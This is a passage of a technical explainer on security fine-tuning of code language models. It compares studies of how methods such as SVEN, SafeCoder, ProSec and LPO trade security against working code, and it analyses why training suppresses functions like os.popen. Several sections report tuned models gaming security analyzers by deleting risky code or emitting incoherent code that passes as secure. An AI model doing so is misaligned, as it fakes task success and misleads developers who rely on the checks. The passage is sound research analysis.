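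Two decisions in the experiment favored CodeGuard+ with Mistral, which had the mildest result. The method requires the user to specify which flaws to guard against, and Dai and colleagues chose these from the flaws the analyzers had found in the original model's code. They also repaired a recurring indentation error in the new programs before testing them, because that error alone would have made most of them fail.

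The published paper also reports an average loss of 9.97% for flagged programs on BigCodeBench. The individual results in the preprint average about 21%, so they are a better guide than the published average.

### Gains, losses and chance

These percentages count only losses. A hardened model may also solve tasks that the original model failed, and with CodeGuard+ the gains sometimes outweighed the losses. For example, the table shows that Qwen lost 54 working programs, but it solved more tasks overall after hardening.

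The two tuning methods usually lowered the joint score, Secure-Pass@1. Dai and colleagues tested whether the changes were larger than chance would explain. On BigCodeBench, SafeCoder lowered the score significantly for four of the five open models, all but Qwen. SVEN also lowered it significantly for four, and its effect on StarCoder was borderline.

The table also understates some losses because it leaves out programs that stopped working and still had a flaw. GPT-4o solved 60.4% of the BigCodeBench tasks without PromSec and 46.2% with it, a net loss of 162 programs. The table accounts for 93 of them, so at least 69 more must have stopped working without becoming secure. PromSec did little to improve security. The share of GPT-4o's programs classified as secure fell from 74.8% to 74.5% under Bandit and rose from 64.0% to 68.6% under Bearer.

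Even without security tuning, a model that picks its tokens partly at random can solve a task in one run and fail it in the next. Dai and colleagues had the computing resources to repeat only the Qwen experiments, which took about 18 days per run on a single processor, and they describe the three runs as consistent. Random variation could explain a good part of a loss like Mistral's six out of 69 working programs, but it is unlikely to explain the loss of half a model's working programs.

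The results on SecCodePLT+ are weaker evidence because the models solved so few of its tasks. GPT-4o solved 8.7%, and CodeLlama produced 82 working programs out of 1,201. SVEN broke 33 of CodeLlama's 43 clean programs there (76.74%). But only two of the 21 pairs showed a clearly significant change in Secure-Pass@1, because the scores were already too low to fall much.

### What was missing from the broken programs

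To find out how the programs broke, Dai and colleagues read 183 that DeepSeek-Coder wrote for BigCodeBench. These programs worked but were flagged as insecure before hardening, and were no longer flagged but didn't work afterward. The researchers sorted them into five groups and settled disagreements by majority vote.

| What happened | SVEN (69 cases) | SafeCoder (20) | CodeGuard+ (31) | PromSec (63) |
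|---|---|---|---|---|
| The vulnerable code was gone | 75% | 60% | 68% | 92% |
| The output was nonsense | 9% | 0% | 6% | 0% |
| The code ignored the instruction | 0% | 0% | 13% | 8% |
| The code had a flaw that the analyzers missed | 3% | 25% | 3% | 0% |
| Something else, such as a missing import | 13% | 15% | 10% | 0% |

In 143 of the 183 programs (78%), the vulnerable code had disappeared. For SVEN and SafeCoder, the two methods that train the model, this happened in 64 of 89. Nonsense, such as the word "task" repeated over and over, was much rarer. So when DeepSeek-Coder failed in this way, it had usually dropped the risky step and kept at least some of the rest.

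Dai and colleagues' choice of cases may make deletion look more typical than it is. They read only programs that went from flagged to clean and stopped working, and deleting the flagged lines is one of the few ways to produce both changes. If a model kept the risky step and broke something else, its program would usually still be flagged, so they would not have read it.

They also didn't classify the larger group of clean programs that broke. With SVEN, DeepSeek-Coder lost 132 of these, nearly twice as many as the 69 in the table. These programs had no flagged code, so deleting it can't explain why they broke. The model may have learned to avoid a function even where its use was safe, as the popen claim predicts, or the tuning may have damaged its coding in general. Reading the 132 programs would help show which happened.

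The description "the vulnerable code was gone" also doesn't specify which function was removed. The missing lines could have started a shell, opened a file, contacted a server or used weak encryption. In the emptied function from the previous section, they created files. The classification shows that hardened models drop risky steps, but not whether they drop `os.popen` more often than others.

One of their examples even runs the other way. The task was to copy an Excel spreadsheet to a new location and read the copy. Qwen's original program did this safely. With CodeGuard+, the new program copied the file by running this:

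```python
os.system(f'cp {original_location} {new_location}')
```

The hardened model had added a shell call where there had been none, and an attacker who controlled either file name could inject a command. CodeGuard+ involves no tuning, so this case doesn't contradict the popen claim, but it shows that a method meant to improve security doesn't always make a model less likely to use the shell.

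### Losses for SafeCoder and ProSec

Wu and colleagues made a second set of measurements. To show that their own method, SecCoderX, was needed, they tested two earlier forms of security tuning, SafeCoder and ProSec, on three models. They therefore had an interest in finding that the earlier methods did badly.

The main score, the Effective Safety Rate (ESR), weights each secure program by its functional score. On CWEval, one of the two security benchmarks used, the functional score is the share of unit tests that the program passes. The other benchmark, CyberSecEval, has no unit tests, so another model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, judged how well each program met its instructions.

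| Model | ESR before tuning | With SafeCoder | With ProSec |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 19.96% | 17.15% (down 14%) | 11.60% (down 42%) |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 28.44% | 19.49% (down 31%) | 13.08% (down 54%) |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 32.45% | 20.15% (down 38%) | 20.53% (down 37%) |

Wu and colleagues summarise these results as a drop of 14% to 54%. These percentages are relative, and the absolute drops range from about 3 to 15 percentage points.

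The two benchmarks give opposite results on whether the tuning made code more secure. On CyberSecEval, ProSec raised the share of secure programs from 62% to 72% for the smaller Qwen model, while the functional score fell by half. On CWEval, the share of secure programs fell from 33% to 15%. A program that no longer runs properly is unlikely to pass CWEval's security tests but can still pass CyberSecEval's analyzer.

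### ProSec's own results

Xu and colleagues' ProSec paper reports the opposite, with "no significant downgrades" in utility and higher average scores after tuning. They measured Pass@1 on multilingual versions of HumanEval and MBPP (the latter called MXEval in the paper).

| Model | HumanEval before | HumanEval after | MXEval before | MXEval after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 32.4% | 34.2% | 40.5% | 44.0% |
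| CodeLlama-7B | 24.9% | 29.0% | 34.5% | 39.9% |

However, Phi-3-mini got slightly worse at Java on both benchmarks. During the same training, the share of vulnerable programs fell from 51% to 33% for Phi-3-mini and from 52% to 26% for CodeLlama. Xu and colleagues suggest that utility rose because security tasks tend to be more complex than ordinary training examples, so practising them helps with hard problems in general.

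The result depends on the mix of security examples and ordinary code in the tuning data. When Xu and colleagues kept only a tenth of the ordinary examples, the share of vulnerable programs dropped to about 6%, the best security score of any of their models, but utility fell from about 43% before tuning to between 12% and 15%.

### Do the benchmarks explain the disagreement?

Both teams tuned CodeLlama-7B but used different tasks to measure whether the code worked. Xu and colleagues used general problems, while the ESR comes from tasks chosen for their security risk. If that explains the disagreement, a ProSec model should do well on general problems and badly on the security-risk tasks when the same team tests both.

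Wu and colleagues ran that comparison using the two security benchmarks plus HumanEval+ and MBPP+, versions of the general benchmarks with more unit tests. Pass@10 is the chance that at least one of ten programs passes the tests.

| Score | CodeLlama-7B, before → after ProSec | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, before → after ProSec |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+, Pass@1 | 26.0% → 26.0% | 75.0% → 68.8% |
| MBPP+, Pass@1 | 37.6% → 38.7% | 57.8% → 55.7% |
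| HumanEval+, Pass@10 | 57.3% → 34.8% | 90.9% → 81.7% |
| MBPP+, Pass@10 | 67.2% → 47.9% | 82.0% → 67.2% |
| CyberSecEval, functional score | 36.3% → 13.9% | 45.6% → 22.7% |
| CWEval, functional score | 42.5% → 27.4% | 59.1% → 24.4% |

The explanation fits CodeLlama well. Its Pass@1 on general problems did not fall, as Xu and colleagues also reported. Its functional score on security tasks fell by more than half on one benchmark and by about a third on the other. Peng and colleagues had noticed the same pattern in a security-tuned CodeLlama. The contrast is also clear for the Qwen model, which lost 6 and 2 points on the general benchmarks and 23 and 35 on the security ones.

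The losses on security tasks are unlikely to be an artifact of the judging model, because CWEval's unit tests also showed them. Poor retraining of ProSec by its rivals doesn't explain them either, at least for CodeLlama and the smaller Qwen. The result for the larger Qwen is less certain because Xu and colleagues had not released a ProSec version of that model. Wu and colleagues made one with training data generated for CodeLlama, though ProSec is meant to generate its data from the model it tunes.

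After ProSec tuning, CodeLlama still solved 26% of the HumanEval+ problems on an average attempt, but the share it solved within ten attempts (Pass@10) fell from 57% to 35%. Its successes had become concentrated on fewer problems, and further attempts no longer helped on many of the others. So ProSec did reduce performance on general problems, but the drop doesn't show in Pass@1, the only measure in Xu and colleagues' main results.

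SafeCoder shows a similar contrast across two studies. The LPO team tested the published SafeCoder version of Mistral-7B and found that its HumanEvalX score rose from 27.4% to 32.8%. In the other study, which used BigCodeBench, SafeCoder broke 58 of Mistral's 69 clean programs, though the set-ups may differ in more than the benchmark.

Function avoidance would cause a loss concentrated on security tasks, since those tasks call for risky functions. But they also tend to involve files, databases and web requests, which give a program more ways to fail. General damage to a model's coding ability could therefore affect them more than the short puzzles in HumanEval. Functional scores can't distinguish between these causes because they treat a program that omits the risky call the same as one with an ordinary bug.

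### Old and small models

The models named in these comparisons date from 2024 or earlier. CodeLlama, Mistral-7B and StarCoder are from 2023, and Qwen2.5-Coder, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, Phi-3-mini and GPT-4o are from 2024. Even the study by Wu and colleagues, which appeared in February 2026, tuned no code model newer than Qwen2.5-Coder. Dai and colleagues chose small and older models to match the ones on which other researchers had developed the methods.

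They expect their conclusions to apply to newer models because they attribute the failures to the design of the methods. However, with PromSec, GPT-3.5-Turbo lost 31% of its clean programs on BigCodeBench and GPT-4o lost 17%, so better models may lose fewer.

In tests by Wu and colleagues, SafeCoder raised CodeLlama's Pass@1 on HumanEval+ from 26% to 35% but lowered the larger Qwen model's from 80% to 62%. SafeCoder's training data includes ordinary coding exercises, which may have improved the weaker model but pulled the stronger one down towards their own level. If so, the same training could do more harm to a current model than it did in 2024.

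Outside researchers could check this on current open-weight models but not on closed commercial ones, because tuning with SVEN, SafeCoder or ProSec requires access to the weights. Dai and colleagues hardened only two commercial models, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o, and did so by rewriting prompts, so the losses in those models are not direct evidence of what security tuning would do to a commercial model.

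## Why would training suppress a function instead of its misuse?

A preference pair marks one program as better than another without giving the reason. In the pair from the first section, the worse program pings a host through `os.popen` and the better one passes a list to `subprocess.run`. An experienced programmer sees that the flaw is pasting outside text into a shell command, but the pair is equally consistent with the cruder rule of never writing `os.popen`.

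Suppose `os.popen` appears in the training data only in rejected programs, and each of those programs also builds its command from untrusted input. The function's name then predicts rejection as well as the untrusted input does. Statisticians call this a confound. Because the two always occur together, the data can't show which one led to rejection, and adding more pairs of the same kind doesn't help.

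Some weaknesses don't have this problem. *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation* (He, Vero et al., 2024), the paper that introduced SafeCoder, gives an example pair for weak encryption (CWE-326). Both programs call `RSA.generate`, one with a 1,024-bit key and the other with the recommended 2,048 bits. Only the key length differs, so the function's name doesn't predict which program is secure. By contrast, the usual repair for command injection replaces the function itself.

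How developers choose preferred answers can worsen the confound. An analyzer that flags shell calls largely by name, as Bandit does, keeps safe uses of `os.popen` out of the preferred answers too. When asked for a program that lists a directory, a model may call `os.system` with a fixed example command. The analyzer finds no injection, but Xu and colleagues deliberately exclude such programs from the preferred answers because they avoid using the user's input instead of handling it safely. This makes sense for teaching repairs, but it also removes harmless shell calls that could have helped the model learn that the name alone isn't the problem.

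In practice, a function rarely appears only in the rejected answers. At least one preferred answer in the data for *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* contained `os.popen`, though as an overlooked vulnerability.

### A toy model

A model with two adjustable numbers shows how far a confound can carry. It is an illustration with invented values, not a measurement. Suppose a program has to run a command, and let p be the probability that the model writes `popen` to do it. The log-odds of that choice, log(p / (1 − p)), are

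log-odds = b + w·x

Here x is 1 if the command contains untrusted input and 0 if it doesn't. The number b is the model's general tendency to use `popen`, and w is the adjustment for untrusted input. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns log-odds z back into a probability.

Before tuning, b = 1 and w = 0, so the model writes `popen` 73% of the time in both situations. Training then uses only examples with untrusted input, where `popen` is always the wrong answer. Training continues until the log-odds of `popen` in these examples fall to −3, a probability of about 5%.

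Any b and w that add up to −3 would fit those examples. Training arrives at one particular pair because each step changes a number in proportion to its gradient, which is the effect of a small change in that number on the loss. When x = 1, raising b slightly changes the log-odds as much as raising w by the same amount, so their gradients are equal and they fall together. The log-odds have to drop by 4, so b falls from 1 to −1 and w from 0 to −2.

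In harmless cases x is 0, so the log-odds equal b, which is now −1. The model writes `popen` in 27% of these cases, down from 73%, even though the training data contained no harmless cases.

If training also includes harmless examples in which `popen` keeps its original rate of 73%, those examples raise b whenever it falls below 1. They don't affect w, because w is multiplied by zero in them. Training can then reach −3 on the unsafe examples only by lowering w, which ends at −4.

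| Stage | b | w | Uses `popen` with untrusted input | Uses `popen` in harmless cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 1 | 0 | 73% | 73% |
| Tuned on unsafe cases only | −1 | −2 | 5% | 27% |
| Tuned on both | 1 | −4 | 5% | 73% |

The harmless examples must involve a decision about running a command. A list-sorting exercise gives the toy model no information about b. He et al. train SafeCoder on security pairs mixed with an ordinary instruction set 5 or 12 times as large. By this logic, the mixture protects `popen` only if some of the ordinary programs run commands.

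The change is split evenly between b and w because the toy model assumes that the signal for untrusted input is as strong as the signal for needing a command. A real model has to infer where a string came from, perhaps across several functions, whereas the name `popen` is explicit. If the signal for untrusted input has half the strength (x = 0.5 in unsafe cases), w moves only half as far as b at each step, and each unit of change in w has half the effect. By the time the log-odds in unsafe cases reach −3, b has fallen to −2.2 and harmless use is down to 10%. With a signal of double strength, b stops at 0.2 and harmless use stays at 55%. The toy model therefore predicts that models worse at detecting untrusted input will avoid `popen` more in harmless cases.

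### What the losses do to a rejected token

The toy model leaves open which loss does the training. SafeCoder uses an unlikelihood loss on the tokens that make a program insecure:

unlikelihood loss = −log(1 − p)

Here p is the probability of one such token, given the instruction and the code before it. At p = 73% the loss is 1.31, and at 5% it is 0.05. A separate term, −log p, applies to the tokens that make the preferred program secure, and it falls as their probability rises.

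Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) works on whole answers and compares them. It uses a frozen copy of the original model as a reference:

m = log [P(y⁺ | x) / P_ref(y⁺ | x)] − log [P(y⁻ | x) / P_ref(y⁻ | x)]

DPO loss = −log σ(β·m)

In these formulas, x is the instruction, y⁺ the preferred program and y⁻ the rejected one. The margin m measures how much further ahead of the rejected program the preferred one is than in the reference model. The constant β sets how quickly the loss levels off as the margin grows.

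SimPO, the default loss in ProSec, drops the reference model and averages over the length of each program. With n⁺ and n⁻ as the numbers of tokens,

d = (β / n⁺)·log P(y⁺ | x) − (β / n⁻)·log P(y⁻ | x)

SimPO loss = −log σ(d − γ)

The constant γ is a target: the loss keeps pressing until the preferred program is ahead by clearly more than γ.

All three losses lower the probability of a rejected token, but they stop at different points. A language model first gives every possible token a score, then converts the scores into probabilities. The derivative of the loss with respect to a token's score shows how hard a training step pushes that score down:

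| Loss | Downward push on a rejected token's score | When the push fades |
|---|---|---|
| Unlikelihood | p | once the token has become rare |
| DPO | β·σ(−β·m)·(1 − p) | once the preferred program is far enough ahead |
| SimPO | (β / n⁻)·σ(γ − d)·(1 − p) | once it is ahead by well over γ |

The unlikelihood loss strongly lowers the probability of `popen` when the model writes it 73% of the time, but has little effect at 5%. DPO and SimPO have no built-in threshold at which `popen` is rare enough, and they can still push strongly against an already rare token if the pair as a whole hasn't separated enough.

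In DPO, the tokens that both programs share before their first difference cancel out, but in SimPO they cancel only if the programs are equally long. If the preferred program has 100 tokens and the rejected one has 80, SimPO pushes down each token in the shared opening a fifth as strongly as each token after it in the rejected program. Security fixes often add code, so this imbalance could be common in security pairs.

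### Why the drop reaches other requests

A model computes a score for `popen` in each context instead of storing a separate probability for every possible request. To get the score, it multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds the results (an inner product). One list, the token's output vector, is the same in every context. The other, the hidden vector, represents the instruction and the code so far.

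A training step that lowers the score of `popen` after one request subtracts a multiple of that request's hidden vector from `popen`'s output vector, which the model uses for every request. This also changes the score after a second request, by an amount proportional to the inner product of the two hidden vectors. If the hidden vectors point in similar directions, the score falls after both requests.

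The toy model is a simple example of this. Its hidden vector is (1, x), which is (1, 1) for unsafe requests and (1, 0) for harmless ones. The inner product of an unsafe request's vector with itself is 2, and with a harmless request's vector it is 1, so the log-odds fell by 4 in unsafe cases and by 2 in harmless ones.

Hidden vectors in real models overlap a great deal. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) compared the hidden vectors for different answers in a general chat dataset and found that over 99% of the inner products in Llama-3-8B were positive. Training that raises or lowers a token's score in one context is therefore likely to move it in the same direction in many others. The token's final probability also depends on how the scores of competing tokens move and how training changes the layers that compute the hidden vectors.

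The spread has limits. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes an experiment with chat answers that applied a single DPO step to one pair. The preferred answer became more likely, as did answers with a similar meaning that weren't in the pair, but the likelihood of unrelated answers barely changed. For `popen`, a request for the administrator's tool is probably similar to a request for the exploitable line counter, since both programs run a command and return its output. Researchers could check whether a code model represents the two requests as similar by comparing their hidden vectors.

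### When the preferred program becomes less likely too

DPO and SimPO depend on the gap between the probabilities of two programs, so the loss can fall while both become less likely. Suppose the preferred and rejected programs each start at 20%, and training lowers the preferred one to 10% and the rejected one to 0.1%. The margin m grows from 0 to 4.6, which lowers the loss, but the model now writes the preferred program half as often. The combined probability of all other programs rises from 60% to 89.9%.

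Lowering the rejected program's probability is often the easier way to widen the margin between it and the preferred program. Cutting it from 2% to 1% widens the margin as much as raising the preferred program's probability from 20% to 40%. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) cites an earlier analysis in which DPO tended to prioritize lowering the rejected response's probability over raising the preferred one's.

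Razin and colleagues use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the probability of the preferred answers. They produced it in a very simple setting, training on a single prompt that asked the model whether it agreed with a statement, with one-word answers. When they trained the small model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to a low of 1%, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" over "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 99% to 3%, but the gains went to harmless variants such as lowercase "yes".

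One explanation is that each training step moves the hidden vector along the difference between the output vectors of the preferred and rejected words. If the two words are alike, much of what they share cancels out, and the remaining direction may have little to do with the preferred word. Other words that lie in that direction become more likely, and these can mean the opposite of the preferred word.

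For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a measure of similarity, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let H⁺ be the sum of the hidden vectors along the preferred answer and H⁻ the sum along the rejected one:

CHES = H⁺·H⁻ − H⁺·H⁺

A high score means that lowering the probability of the rejected answer reduces the preferred answer's probability by more than direct training raises it. When models were trained on groups of 512 chat pairs, the preferred answers lost the most probability in the groups with the highest scores and gained probability in those with the lowest.

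The damage can extend to the very behavior the training was meant to strengthen. Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. In over 70% of the pairs both answers were refusals, so the model was mostly learning to prefer one refusal over another. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the drop.

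Displacement also occurs on prompts outside the training set. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that the average likelihood of both preferred and rejected answers fell on held-out test data. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) finds that the lost probability moves to answers outside the training data. In code, such an answer could be a sound program, an empty function or nonsense.

The popen confound makes a model avoid `os.popen` in favour of something else. Displacement could also make the model less likely to write the `subprocess.run` version that the developers wanted as a replacement.

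### Does this happen with code?

DPO can make preferred programs less likely along with rejected ones, at least for pairs that concern correctness or speed. In *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences*, Yin, Ni and colleagues (2025) trained three small code models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters and checked the probabilities of 500 sets of answers every 100 steps. Supervised fine-tuning made the preferred programs more likely. Under DPO, the probabilities of both preferred and rejected programs fell, with the rejected ones falling more. Starting with supervised fine-tuning didn't prevent the decline.

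They describe the lost probability as squeezed onto the answer that the model already considered most likely. An example with three possible answers shows why the DPO loss allows this. The answers start at 30%, 20% and 50%, and the only preference pair in the data ranks the first above the second. If training moves them to 20%, 0% and 80%, the DPO loss is zero, its lowest possible value, even though the preferred answer has lost a third of its probability. The third answer, which is not in the data, has gained 30 percentage points.

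Squeezing might explain why CodeLlama kept its Pass@1 on HumanEval+ after ProSec tuning but lost much of its Pass@10. But the study didn't include probability measurements, and other kinds of training can also make a model's answers less varied.

Pairs of nearly identical programs appear to be a particular problem. *IterPref* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) took its pairs from debugging sessions in which a model had changed a few lines of a failing program until it passed its tests. After ordinary DPO on these pairs, DeepSeek-Coder-7B solved 69.5% of HumanEval instead of 75.6%, and CodeQwen1.5-7B solved 79.3% instead of 83.5%. *IterPref* attributes the drop to the code that both programs share, which the loss rewards in one and penalises in the other. When only the changed lines of the rejected program were penalised (a kind of masking discussed in the next section), the scores were 76.2% and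 89.6%. This evidence is less direct than Yin and colleagues', because it comes from test results and not probabilities. The harm also varied by benchmark. Ordinary DPO improved DeepSeek-Coder's MBPP score and left its average over all the tests unchanged.

A secure program and its insecure counterpart may differ in a single line, but similar text doesn't establish that the pair is prone to displacement. Razin and colleagues found that edit distance, a count of the changes that turn one text into the other, didn't predict displacement in their chat data. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) likewise links displacement to similarity in the model's representations. Length may even make displacement less likely in security pairs. A security fix that adds checks makes the preferred program longer, and in the chat data the preferred answer was often longer in pairs with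 low CHES scores and shorter in pairs with high ones.

Researchers have trained models on security pairs with DPO and SimPO, but they have reported only the results of the training, not the probabilities of the answers. Yin and colleagues made 3,145 security pairs by inserting flaws into solutions to programming puzzles. DPO raised the share of secure programs on CyberSecEval by 0.6 to 3.5 percentage points across six models, compared with 12.8 to 16.6 points for supervised fine-tuning. Displacement is only one possible reason for DPO's weak gain. Yin and colleagues also did not report whether the security-tuned models' code worked.

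*Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* tested both DPO and SimPO on its security pairs. The resulting models scored within 0.6 points of those trained with supervised fine-tuning alone on HumanEvalX, and within 2 points on the rate of insecure programs in the SecurityEval benchmark. If displacement occurred, it did not visibly harm general coding. However, general benchmarks can miss losses on security tasks, as they did in ProSec's results. Displacement on security pairs therefore remains untested. Testing for it would require recording the probability of the preferred programs before and after training.

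### Three causes of avoidance

Any of three things could make a model stop using `popen`: confounded training data, a training loss whose effects spread across contexts, or a score that rewards deletion. None of the experiments described so far shows that any of these made a model stop using a particular function, but there is some evidence for each in code models.

The best evidence that confounded data causes suppression is a report of the opposite effect, overuse. Xu and colleagues report that a model trained only on security pairs may overuse features that appear only in the preferred programs. They illustrate this with an imagined function, `sanitize`, that the model adds everywhere, even to programs that only print text to the command line. They don't name a function that a model actually overused or give any counts. Their report and the way training works suggest that a function seen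 only in *rejected* programs would disappear from harmless ones, but this is an inference.

Utility collapsed when training kept only a tenth of the ordinary examples, which also supports this explanation. Many of those examples mark the security fix as the worse answer to an ordinary request, so they teach the model that a fix is not always preferred. But the collapse on general programming problems seems too large to come from avoiding a few functions alone, and looks more like broad damage.

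The effect of a training loss can spread to harmless requests even when the data contain some harmless examples, because every update on an unsafe request also changes the probabilities for similar requests. In the toy model, the confounded data allow b to fall, which also affects harmless cases because they depend on b. Adding harmless examples can fix the confounded data, while changing the loss can limit how much each update affects similar requests.

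Yin and colleagues' probability curves show that preference training can suppress code that nobody marked as bad. The evidence that security training does the same is indirect. Xu and colleagues first trained a model for 1,000 steps on security pairs alone. They then identified ordinary answers that became less likely as the security fixes became more likely, and gave those answers priority in the final training data. In one test, prioritizing these answers instead of picking the same number of ordinary examples at random reduced the share of vulnerable programs from 32.8% to 27.5% and left utility at about 42%. The method assumes that security training disturbs ordinary answers, but the team didn't publish how far the probabilities of those answers fell.

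Whether training encourages a model to delete code depends on how programs are scored. An analyzer passes an empty function, so a developer who selects programs by its results alone may select some that leave out the hard part. Xu and colleagues saw a similar problem when they asked models to repair vulnerable code. Some repairs skipped whole blocks with a remark such as "remain unchanged", and the team had to filter them out by keyword and length before training.

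Removing the part of LPO's loss that preserves the rest of the program caused a related problem. StarCoder2's share of insecure programs on SecurityEval fell from 11.4% to 8.0%, but its HumanEvalX score also dropped, from 38.9% to 27.4%. According to the LPO paper, such models "hack" the reward by writing incoherent code, or code that doesn't parse, which analyzers can mistake for secure code.

LPO trains on fixed pairs and never runs an analyzer on what the model writes during training, so the model can't have learned to write incoherent code from the analyzer's scores. More likely, training on a few security tokens without protecting the others damaged the model's code, and the analyzer then gave the damaged code a good score. In pair-based training, a score that rewards deletion affects the model indirectly, by influencing which programs people put in the training data and which version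 of the model they keep. It could teach deletion directly only if the analyzer's results on the model's own programs were part of the training signal.

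## Does limiting the training loss to security tokens preserve function?

A secure program and its insecure counterpart usually share most of their text. If training treats every token alike, much of it is on code unrelated to the flaw, and it may damage that code. A security mask marks each token 1 if it helps make the program secure or insecure, and 0 otherwise. The security part of the loss then applies only to the tokens marked 1.

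Whether a loss mask preserves a function such as `popen` depends on which tokens it marks and on what keeps the model's other behavior from changing.

### SVEN: a prefix and three loss terms

He and Vechev (2023), in *Large Language Models for Code*, used masks to train SVEN, one of the two tuning methods that Dai and colleagues later tested. SVEN leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains a prefix, a short sequence of vectors placed before the user's prompt that influences every token the model generates. The prefix adds about 0.1% to the model's parameters, and removing it restores the original model. He and Vechev trained two prefixes together, one for secure code and one for vulnerable code. A user who wants secure code attaches only the first.

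The training data is 803 pairs of programs from GitHub, each showing a function before and after a security fix. Comparing the two versions produces the mask. In one pair, the fix changes `await self.content` to `markupsafe.escape(await self.content)`, which neutralises hostile scripts on a web page. A character-by-character comparison marks only the added characters in the secure version and nothing in the insecure one. He and Vechev therefore mark the whole changed line in the insecure version, so that the prefixes have something to learn from it.

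The loss has three terms:

SVEN loss = L_LM + w_CT·L_CT + w_KL·L_KL

The first two apply to marked tokens. L_LM makes them more probable under the prefix that matches the program, and L_CT widens the gap between that prefix and the opposite one. L_KL applies to the unmarked tokens. At each of them, it compares the model's probabilities for every possible next token with and without the prefix, and it penalises any difference. (KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are.)

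The secure prefix raised the share of secure programs from 59.1% to 92.3% for the 2.7-billion-parameter version of CodeGen, a code model. Pass@1 on HumanEval fell from 14.0% to 11.7%, a loss of about a sixth, though He and Vechev call such reductions slight. The smaller and larger CodeGen models also lost a little, while another model, InCoder, gained a percentage point.

Masking helped, as He and Vechev got the worst result of all the masks they tried when they marked every token as changed. They still had to trade security against functional correctness when weighting the loss terms. Raising w_CT above 4 badly damaged functional correctness, and raising w_KL above 1.6 kept the model so close to its original behaviour that security suffered.

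### SafeCoder: ordinary examples as protection

SafeCoder keeps the masks and drops the KL term. Its likelihood and unlikelihood losses, described in the previous section, apply only to the tokens that differ between the two programs, on average about 9% of all tokens. It relies on the ordinary instruction examples in its training data to preserve the model's other abilities.

He and colleagues also trained two models without the masks, so that the security losses covered whole programs:

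| Model | Masks | Secure programs | HumanEval Pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder-1B | yes | 92.1% | 19.4% |
| StarCoder-1B | no | 79.9% | 20.1% |
| Phi-2 | yes | 90.9% | 46.1% |
| Phi-2 | no | 80.3% | 47.1% |

The masks improved security by 11 or 12 points but did not improve Pass@1, which was slightly higher without them. In SafeCoder, then, masking makes security training more effective. The ordinary examples protect general coding fairly well. Across six models, adding SafeCoder to ordinary instruction tuning lowered HumanEval Pass@1 by 0.9 to 2.7 points.

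He et al. compared SafeCoder with a version of SVEN adapted to the same data, testing SVEN at eight values of w_KL from 0.2 to 25.6. Values that improved SVEN's functional correctness made its code less secure, while SafeCoder scored well on both measures.

That comparison used HumanEval, where risky functions rarely come up. Dai and colleagues found that on BigCodeBench, each method broke more than half of at least one model's clean programs. Both methods mask their security losses, so masking does not guarantee that working code will keep working.

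### LPO's loss, term by term

LPO, the method from *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding*, adds masks to the SimPO loss. Training has two stages, both using DiSCo, a set of about 10,000 pairs of secure and insecure Python programs generated with GPT-4o. Supervised fine-tuning first teaches the model to name the security weakness, briefly explain why one version of the code is vulnerable and the other is not, and then write the secure program. LPO then trains the model to prefer the secure program over the insecure one.

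Let m⁺ₜ be 1 if token t of the secure program is marked and 0 if it isn't, and define m⁻ₜ the same way for the insecure program. As before, n⁺ and n⁻ are the lengths of the two programs. Each P below is the probability of one token, given the instruction, the reasoning and the code so far.

Δ = (β / n⁺)·Σ m⁺ₜ·log P(y⁺ₜ) − (β / n⁻)·Σ m⁻ₜ·log P(y⁻ₜ)

LPO loss = −log σ(Δ − γ) − α·Σ (1 − m⁺ₜ)·log P(y⁺ₜ)

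Δ grows as the marked secure tokens become more probable and the marked insecure tokens become less probable. The term −log σ(Δ − γ) is the SimPO loss with most of the tokens removed.

The last term is the regularizer, with weight α = 0.05. It applies ordinary supervised fine-tuning to the unmarked tokens of the secure answer. As the formula is written, these tokens include the reasoning, because the masks are 0 there. The team set β to 10 and γ to 5.4 for LPO, compared with 2 and 0.5 for SimPO.

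### The masks on a popen pair

To build the masks, the team splits both programs into tokens with the model's tokenizer and compares the two sequences using Python's `difflib` library. Tokens that appear only in the secure sequence get a 1 in m⁺, and those that appear only in the insecure sequence get a 1 in m⁻.

Here is the result for the ping example from the first section, written as a return statement. Carets show the marked tokens. For simplicity, each name, string and symbol counts as one token, although a real tokenizer would split some of them.

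```
Insecure:
return os.popen("ping -c 1 " + host).read()
       ^^ ^^^^^ ^^^^^^^^^^^^ ^       ^^^^^^

Secure:
return subprocess.run(["ping", "-c", "1", host],
       ^^^^^^^^^^ ^^^ ^^^^^^^^ ^^^^^ ^^^^     ^^
       capture_output=True, text=True).stdout
       ^^^^^^^^^^^^^^^^^^^^ ^^^^^^^^^  ^^^^^^
```

The masks cover 7 of the 13 tokens in the insecure version and 19 of the 25 in the secure one. The programmer's mistake was using the plus sign to join outside text to a shell command. The mask includes the plus sign but gives it the same weight as `os`, `popen` and `read`. The variable `host`, which holds the outside text, appears in both versions and is unmarked.

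The proportions are smaller in full programs, though still larger than "localized" might suggest. On average, the masks cover 15.6% of the tokens in DiSCo's insecure programs and 26.1% in its secure ones. Some of those tokens have little to do with the flaw. In one published pair, the insecure program downloads a web page using an outdated encryption protocol and without checking the site's certificate. The secure version fixes both problems but also adds a timeout, a response status check and an error handler. `difflib` marks these additions as well as the fix, so training favours them all. This may partly explain the extra try-except blocks that the team later noticed in failed programs.

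### What each part of LPO contributes

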